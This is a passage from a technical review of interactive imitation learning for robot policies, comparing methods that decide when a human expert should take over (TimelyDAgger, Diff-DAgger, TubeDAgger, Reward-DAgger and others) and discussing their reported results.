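- If the expert doesn't undo anything and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the request probably came too early, and the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

The update is

new threshold = old threshold × exp(−βy),

where y is 1 for "too late", −1 for "too early" and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a late request lowers the threshold by about 10% and an early one raises it by about 11%, so one of each cancels out.

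This rule needs no extra work from the expert, but it adjusts the threshold only after takeovers. If the threshold is so high that the robot fails without requesting help, the rule does not lower it. The rule could also adjust the threshold wrongly when the robot's route was fine and the expert backs away only because they prefer another.

The main comparison covered 15 combinations of task and pretrained policy, again with equal numbers of expert actions. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of them. Its policies succeeded 70% of the time on average across all 15, against 52% for Diff-DAgger (a gate designed for diffusion policies), 49% for complete demonstrations and 47% for the "human-gated" method. None of the methods used ensemble disagreement.

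The expert in these simulations was a program, and the "human-gated" method was a rule that called this program after a failure. A person can often see a failure coming, so the results don't show that a robot times takeovers better than a person does. They do suggest that takeovers after a failure are a poor source of data, because this rule beat complete demonstrations in only 3 of the 15 combinations.

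Detecting failures well doesn't guarantee good training data. In one block-stacking test, TimelyDAgger's signal separated failed runs from successful ones perfectly, yet its policy succeeded only 67% of the time, compared with 76% for the failure-triggered rule. On what appears to be the drawer task from the timing test, its policy succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 78% when the expert always took over at step 80. The feedback rule improved results on both tasks used to test its removal, but it evidently doesn't always find the best moment for takeover.

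In a physical test, a robot had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it into a board that had moved. TimelyDAgger did best, followed by human gating and then complete demonstrations. When the expert took over late under human gating, they had to realign the connector and retry the insertion. The physical test is weaker evidence than the simulations because the researchers report selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method.

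### What late takeovers hide

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that gradually leaves its path and heads for a tree. An expert who steps in just before the crash shows the robot how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path. The robot will probably leave the path again, and the expert will have to step in again.

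To measure the effect, they trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid with equal amounts of expert data but different delays before takeover. The expert was a program, so they could control the delay precisely. The learner's reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Runs also ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which action was at fault. Some methods learn from the timing of a takeover by treating the steps just before it as bad. This is reasonable if the expert reacts at once, but after a long delay those steps include harmless actions as well as the mistake. When Zhu and colleagues marked all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, the learner performed poorly.

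Their own method asks the expert to rate each delay afterwards on a four-point scale, from stepping in after a minor mistake to stepping in too late to prevent a crash. It assumes that the expert takes over once the total cost of recent mistakes exceeds a tolerance, and that a longer delay means a higher tolerance. Under these assumptions, a stretch of driving that led to a takeover has a higher total cost than any stretch that led to none at the same or a lower tolerance. A network learns from many such pairs to estimate the cost of individual actions, and the learner then trains to avoid high-cost actions.

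On a simulated highway with human experts, this method reduced the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road to 34%, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised runs, and without them the share was 50%. The method also needs good ratings, as rougher ones raised the share to 58%. At a simulated intersection, it completed the task no more often than HG-DAgger.

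People probably often take over late. Zhu and colleagues' experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the learner would recover. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many human corrections came very late in the robot's movement, and the timing of these late corrections revealed less about the person's goal. A robot gate that triggers early enough avoids this delay, but some of it returns if the person has to put down other work first.

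### Takeovers that last too long

An expert who keeps control for too long adds demonstrations of things the robot can already do. Tang and Zhi (2026) argue in *AutoIntervene* that this dilutes the useful corrections. Their robot compares its camera images and proposed actions with a memory of successful runs, and calls the operator when the match is poor. While the operator works, the robot keeps proposing actions without executing them. It takes back control once two checks in a row show a good match with any stage of the task, since the operator may have completed part of it. As in LazyDAgger, the standard for taking back control is stricter than the one for keeping it.

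Tang and Zhi compared this gate with an operator who decided when to switch in both directions. After two rounds of training on seven two-armed tasks, policies trained with the gate succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 68.6% for those trained with operator-chosen switches. The operator spent 122.9 seconds per task at the controls with the gate and 179.9 seconds when choosing the switches. Ten more complete demonstrations per task took about 466 seconds and gave a success rate of 56.0%.

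This is better evidence about human gating than the TimelyDAgger simulations, because a person made the decisions. But the two methods differed in both when takeovers began and when they ended, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from shorter takeovers. The times also exclude any time the operator spent waiting and watching.

A return rule based on discrepancy can keep the operator in control too long. In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by five centimetres so that the robot would fail to grasp its lid. Their version of LazyDAgger called the operator in 4 of 10 trials and then never returned control, because the policy's actions stayed too different from the operator's during the recovery. AutoIntervene switched correctly in both directions in all ten trials.

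Long takeovers can be worthwhile. ThriftyDAgger's were much longer than those of its ensemble-only version and produced better policies, and TimelyDAgger's expert always finishes the task. A long takeover probably helps when the learner still has trouble with the rest of the task and wastes effort otherwise. *RaC* (2025) recommends ending the run after an intervention instead of letting the robot continue. The later stages would otherwise start from states the person helped create, which may differ from those the robot would reach alone, and the time is better spent on the stages where the robot is failing.

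## Takeover signals that replace the ensemble in newer robot policies

Most of the ensembles described so far consisted of small networks that output one action at a time. Many robots now run much larger policies that generate a sequence of actions at once. Training several copies of such a policy takes a lot of computation, and the copies may disagree just because the task has more than one good solution. Newer gates therefore need only one copy. Some monitor how the policy generates its actions, while others compare the robot's state with those the expert usually visits, or estimate how much of the task is done.

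### How a diffusion policy generates actions

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from an expert's actions. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to predict that noise from the corrupted sequence and the robot's observation. To control the robot, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in steps until a usable sequence is left. Because the starting noise is random, the policy can propose different sequences for the same observation, so it can learn several ways of doing a task without averaging them.

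*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) trained diffusion policies to stack cubes, push a T-shaped block and plug in a charger. In the stacking task, the policy generated 32 actions at a time, and the robot executed eight of them before the policy generated a new sequence. Many vision-language-action models also generate action sequences by diffusion or a closely related method.

### What several copies cost

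Lee and colleagues timed a full update of the image-based pushing policy. It took 0.54 hours with their single-policy gate and about 4.2 hours, or 7.8 times as long, with an ensemble of five. Training alone took about five times as long, as expected for five policies. Setting the threshold took 48 times as long, because all five policies had to generate actions for the entire training set.

Four hours of training is manageable for a research project, but a policy with billions of parameters takes far longer to train, and the robot also has to run every copy in the ensemble. Dropout needs only one network, but it can't always replace an ensemble. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that dropout is of limited use in models pretrained without it.

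Developers who train their own policy can include dropout from the start. *VR-DAgger* (2026) uses dropout to find the three most uncertain moments in each failed run, so a person can correct short clips instead of watching the whole run. This saves labelling effort after the run, much as DADAgger does, but doesn't trigger a takeover.

Pretraining may also weaken the ensemble's signal, which depends on the networks starting from different weights. Copies of one pretrained model start with mostly the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes unless fine-tuning makes them differ.

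### Two good routes round an obstacle

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem of multiple solutions with a simulated robot that must go around a circle to reach a goal. Half the demonstrations go clockwise and half anticlockwise. An ensemble of diffusion policies disagrees strongly where the routes divide, although every member's route is good.

If five policies each steer at −0.5 or +0.5 at random, the variance is at least 0.16 in 15 cases out of 16, so a gate with a limit below 0.16 would call the expert at almost every such fork. If the designer instead sets the limit from the disagreement in training data that contain many forks, the limit may end up above 0.24, the variance of a three-to-two split. The gate then does not call the expert in an unfamiliar state where the variance is slightly below 0.24.

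In the pushing task, the ensemble gate both raised false alarms and missed failures. When all the demonstrations came from one expert program, the gate triggered a call for help in every failing run, but also in 89% of the successful ones. When the demonstrations came from two programs that tended to rotate the block in opposite directions, it triggered a call in only 29% of the failing runs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the high variance in the training data made the gate insensitive. The two tests also used different threshold settings, so the second expert may not explain the whole change.

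Long action sequences can also inflate the variance, because two sequences that differ slightly at the start can be far apart 32 actions later. Comparing only the first few actions avoids this but may miss a real disagreement about later ones.

### Diff-DAgger: testing the policy on its own proposal

Diff-DAgger replaces variance with the loss that the diffusion policy used in training. At each check, the robot does the following:

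1. The policy generates a sequence of actions a for the current observation o.
2. The program adds random noise to a many times over, in varying amounts, and the network tries to predict the noise each time.
3. The program averages the squared errors:

loss(o, a) = average of ‖noise added − noise predicted‖².

4. If this loss is higher than 99% of the losses on the expert's own actions in the training data, the check counts as a violation. The expert takes over after one or two violations in a row, depending on the task, and finishes the task.

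(Lee and colleagues trained the network to predict a mixture of noise and action instead of the noise alone, but the test works the same way.)

At the fork, the loss stays low whichever route the policy proposes, because the network was trained to remove noise from both. It was not trained on unfamiliar states, so its predictions there tend to be worse.

Requiring two violations in a row prevents many false alarms. The limit is set so that 1% of the training examples exceed it. If a robot made 50 independent checks in familiar states, it would have a 39% chance of at least one violation but only about a 0.5% chance of two in a row. High losses probably come in runs, which would make the real benefit smaller.

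Lee and colleagues ran policies with a success rate of about half without expert help, 100 times per task, and recorded when each gate would have called the expert. Each cell below gives the share of failing runs with a call, which should be high, followed by the share of successful runs with a call, which should be low.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble of five | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
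| Stacking | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

Diff-DAgger distinguished failing from successful runs better than the other gates in every task. But the plugging results must contain a mistake, because the overall accuracies published for the ensemble and ThriftyDAgger are impossible given these rates. Diff-DAgger called the expert in nearly half of the successful runs with two experts, so it did not fully solve the problem of multiple solutions.

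When trained from camera images on equal numbers of demonstrations, Diff-DAgger's policies succeeded in 79 to 94 of 100 test runs, depending on the task, and the ensemble's policies succeeded in 37 to 83. The ensemble's policies did worse than plain behaviour cloning in seven of eight comparisons. A likely reason is that when the gate missed a failure, the robot continued until the time limit, and the expert had to start from wherever it had ended up. Such demonstrations may have little to do with the step the robot got wrong. On a physical robot, Lee and colleagues compared Diff-DAgger only with behaviour cloning. Diff-DAgger succeeded in 16 of 20 trials of stacking and 19 of 20 trials of loading bread into a toaster, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 12 and 16.

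Like doubt, the diffusion loss measures how familiar a situation is, so it can also miss a small error in a bottleneck. Other groups' tests of the diffusion loss have been less favourable. In *TimelyDAgger*, a monitor of the policy's internal features separated failing runs from successful ones better than the diffusion loss did in all 13 comparisons.

### Conflicting directions in the denoising process

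He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, also use a single diffusion policy, but their robot deliberately asks for help at a fork. Their method requires a policy that outputs target positions for the gripper. The noise the network predicts at a given position can then be read as an arrow that points towards where the gripper should go. The gate works as follows:

1. The program picks many positions close to the gripper and asks the network for an arrow at each.
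2. It sorts the arrows into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell curves.
3. It computes

uncertainty = conflict between clusters + α × spread within clusters.

4. If the result exceeds a threshold, a person controls the robot for four steps, and the program checks again.

The conflict term is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of clusters, where θ is the angle between their mean directions. For two clusters, it is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The spread term matters when there is only one cluster, since there is no other cluster to conflict with. The threshold is the value that 5% of the states in a separate validation set exceed.

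A call at a fork is a false alarm if the operator doesn't care which way the robot goes. If both routes round an obstacle lead to the same place, the call wastes the operator's time. But in one simulated task, the robot had to open one of three drawers, and the training data didn't specify which. Left alone, it opened the bottom drawer in 85% of runs, the middle one in 15% and the top one never. With this gate, it called the operator when it had to choose, and completed the task by itself once the operator had steered it towards the right drawer.

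The main test measured how many steps of human control each method needed for the robot to succeed every time.

| Task | He and colleagues' method | Diff-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Length of a full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 21.2 | 147.8 |
| Opening a drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 114.8 |

In cup stacking, the policy never succeeded without help, but it succeeded every time with an average of 5.4 human steps, or between one and two calls. The gate triggered these calls when the cups had to line up and one partly hid the other from the camera.

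These figures don't measure the quality of the gates alone. He and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger's policy was less capable on its own, so they had to set a low threshold to reach a perfect success rate. They also found that ThriftyDAgger's ensemble gave good uncertainty estimates in situations similar to the training data. Diff-DAgger needed more help than ThriftyDAgger in cup stacking and about as much in the other tasks, a much weaker result for Diff-DAgger than Lee and colleagues obtained.

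On a physical robot, training on 80 steps of human control from the calls also raised success at lifting unfamiliar objects from 16% to 63%. Training on 132 steps from complete demonstrations raised it to 31%.

He and colleagues also tried plain variance across the outputs of a single diffusion policy. In cup stacking, the variance was highest while the robot approached the first cup, which was easy, and low during failed insertions. So variance can produce both false alarms and missed failures even without an ensemble.

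### TubeDAgger: staying close to the expert's usual path

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, use a gate that ignores the learner's actions. Before training, a program runs the expert from many slightly different starting states. For each moment t, it fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability, which was 80% in the experiments. These ellipsoids in sequence form a tube. The robot then measures how far its state s is from the centre of the tube:

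distance = ‖A(s − c)‖ / r,

where c is the centre at that moment, r is the radius, and the matrix A rescales the ellipsoid into a sphere. The distance is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. In one setting, the expert takes over above 0.8 and keeps control until the distance falls below 0.5, which is the same kind of hysteresis that LazyDAgger uses.

The tube stays the same as the learner changes, so nobody has to recalibrate the gate after each round. But the robot must match the expert's timing. If it does everything correctly but two seconds late, the program compares its state with the wrong part of the tube.

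Obstacles that can be passed on either side are also a problem. An ellipsoid has no holes, so one that contains both the left and right routes also contains the obstacle between them, and the learner could head straight for the obstacle without leaving the tube. Lemmel and colleagues demonstrate the method on a navigation task with walls, but they compare it with other gates on locomotion and balancing tasks.

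Those tests took place in simulation, with five training runs per method and the best thresholds found for each. The table gives the trained learner's median reward and the average number of context switches before it could do the task alone.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | LazyDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant", reward | 8,066 | 8,013 | 7,740 |
| Ant, context switches | 220 | 242 | 187 |
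| HalfCheetah, reward | 10,790 | 10,197 | 9,135 |
| HalfCheetah, context switches | 109 | 536 | 84 |

TubeDAgger needed the fewest switches, but EnsembleDAgger produced the better policy in both tasks, with an 18% higher reward on HalfCheetah. EnsembleDAgger used five times as many parameters, which may have helped. TubeDAgger's advantage in switching is hard to quantify because an appendix to the same paper gives different counts, including 10 instead of 187 for TubeDAgger on the ant.

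Lemmel and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that their method doesn't require tuning thresholds for each task. When the tube covered only the robot's observations, the HalfCheetah reward was 7,338 with limits of 0.8 and 0.5, but 4,365 with limits of 1 and 0.8.

### Reward-DAgger: watching the task instead of the policy

Reward-DAgger ignores both the policy's uncertainty and the expert's usual path. It uses a separate pretrained model, Robometer-4B, which looks at the camera images and the written instruction and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate calls the expert in two situations:

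- **A sharp drop.** Over the last 75 estimates, progress has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its highest point in that period.
- **A long plateau.** Over the last 225 estimates, progress shows no upward trend.

The program measures the trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every estimate is higher than the one before, −1 if every estimate is lower, and close to 0 if there is no trend. A drop requires a correlation below −0.9, and a plateau requires one below 0. If the robot drops a cup and progress falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.30, the gate calls the expert. A steady fall from 0.60 to 0.58 also has a correlation of −1, but it is too small to count as a drop. If the robot keeps missing its grasp and progress hovers around 0.40, the gate calls the expert once the plateau has lasted long enough.

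Li and colleagues chose these settings on four simulated tasks, then used them everywhere without retraining the progress model or adjusting the gate. On two other simulated tasks, the gate classified runs about as accurately as one tuned for the task and triggered only 2 to 3% later.

To test detection, they recorded 200 runs by a diffusion policy on each of four simulated household tasks and used 150 of them for evaluation. They scored each method by averaging the share of failing runs in which its gate called the expert and the share of successful runs in which it did not. With its best settings, Reward-DAgger scored at least 96% on every task. ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger, and He and colleagues' method all scored lower.

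They then ran three rounds of training in simulation, with a large pretrained policy as the expert and 3,000 expert actions per round. Performance improved on all four tasks. Reward-DAgger's final success rate, averaged over three repetitions, was the highest on two tasks and close to the best on the other two.

In the physical tests, a large pretrained policy controlled a robot arm, and a human expert supplied 1,500 actions in each of two rounds. The table shows the policy's success rate without expert help before training and after the second round. Each rate is based on 20 trials.

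| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger improved the policy on every task, while ThriftyDAgger made it worse at stacking and Diff-DAgger made it worse at the bread task. ThriftyDAgger finished ahead on the bread task by one trial. With each method tested in only 20 trials per task, even the gap in stacking could be due to chance. Over all four tasks, Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 trials, Diff-DAgger's in 44 and ThriftyDAgger's in 42. If the methods were equally good, a gap as large as that between 51 and 42 would occur about 15% of the time.

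Fewer false alarms may explain Reward-DAgger's lead. It rarely called the expert during runs that were going well, whereas Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger often did. The expert finishes the task after every call, so each false alarm uses some of the 1,500 actions on things the robot could already do. In nine of twelve comparisons, Reward-DAgger also had the best return on human effort, which weighs success with help against how often the robot needs it. However, the human expert didn't take over in those evaluation runs; when the gate called for help, a person judged whether the situation was still recoverable.

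The gate's performance depends on its progress model. When Li and colleagues replaced Robometer with another progress model, the final success rate was 70% instead of 80% in stacking and 25% instead of 40% with the marker. Robometer's training data included the same task or a closely related one for three of the four physical tasks, but it also did well on the fourth, the basket task, which was unlike its training data.

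### Early warnings and late evidence

A progress gate can respond only after something has gone wrong, and Li and colleagues describe their method as "reactive rather than preemptive". In simulation, with 20 estimates per second, the gate needs 3.75 seconds of data to detect a drop and 11.25 seconds to detect a plateau. More accurate settings also take longer to call the expert. On one task, the gate called the expert an average of 7.4 seconds into a failing run with settings that classified 80% of runs correctly, and 15.6 seconds in with settings that reached 95%.

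The delay is harmless if the robot only misses its grasp, since the expert can then pick up the object. But Gao et al. note that a failure may also damage an object or prevent the robot from continuing its original plan. Suppose a robot carries a glass to a shelf and sets it down too close to the edge. Estimated progress rises until the glass falls, and by then it is too late for the expert to help. For a similar reason, He et al. rejected a gate that monitors changes between successive plans. The gate needed past actions to detect trouble, and by then a robot stacking cups could already have knocked over the other cup.

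Uncertainty, the diffusion loss and the distance from a tube can all rise before an accident if the state that leads to it is unfamiliar, but in practice the warning doesn't always come. In one run that Lee and colleagues illustrate, a charger began to slip from the robot's grip. Diff-DAgger called the expert at 9.1 seconds, while the charger was slipping, and ThriftyDAgger called at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped it. The ensemble gate never called the expert, and the run timed out at 25 seconds.

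An ensemble remains a sensible choice for a small policy that outputs one action at a time, when the expert has essentially one way of acting. Training and running five small networks takes little compute, and the ensemble produced the best policies in Lemmel and colleagues' two locomotion tasks. For a large pretrained policy and a task with several good solutions, the evidence favours a progress gate, provided that the robot's mistakes are reversible.

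Where mistakes are irreversible, false alarms may be worth accepting. If a needless call takes a minute of the expert's time and a breakage takes ten hours to repair, a call is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 600 chance of preventing a breakage. A low limit on doubt would make sense near such a hazard, even for a large policy, if the developers have enough compute for the copies. A progress gate could also detect when the robot gets stuck in a familiar place. But doubt doesn't measure the probability of breakage, and no limit on it catches an error that all the networks share. A robot that can do serious harm in familiar states also needs protection that doesn't depend on its uncertainty, such as a limit on force or a person watching.
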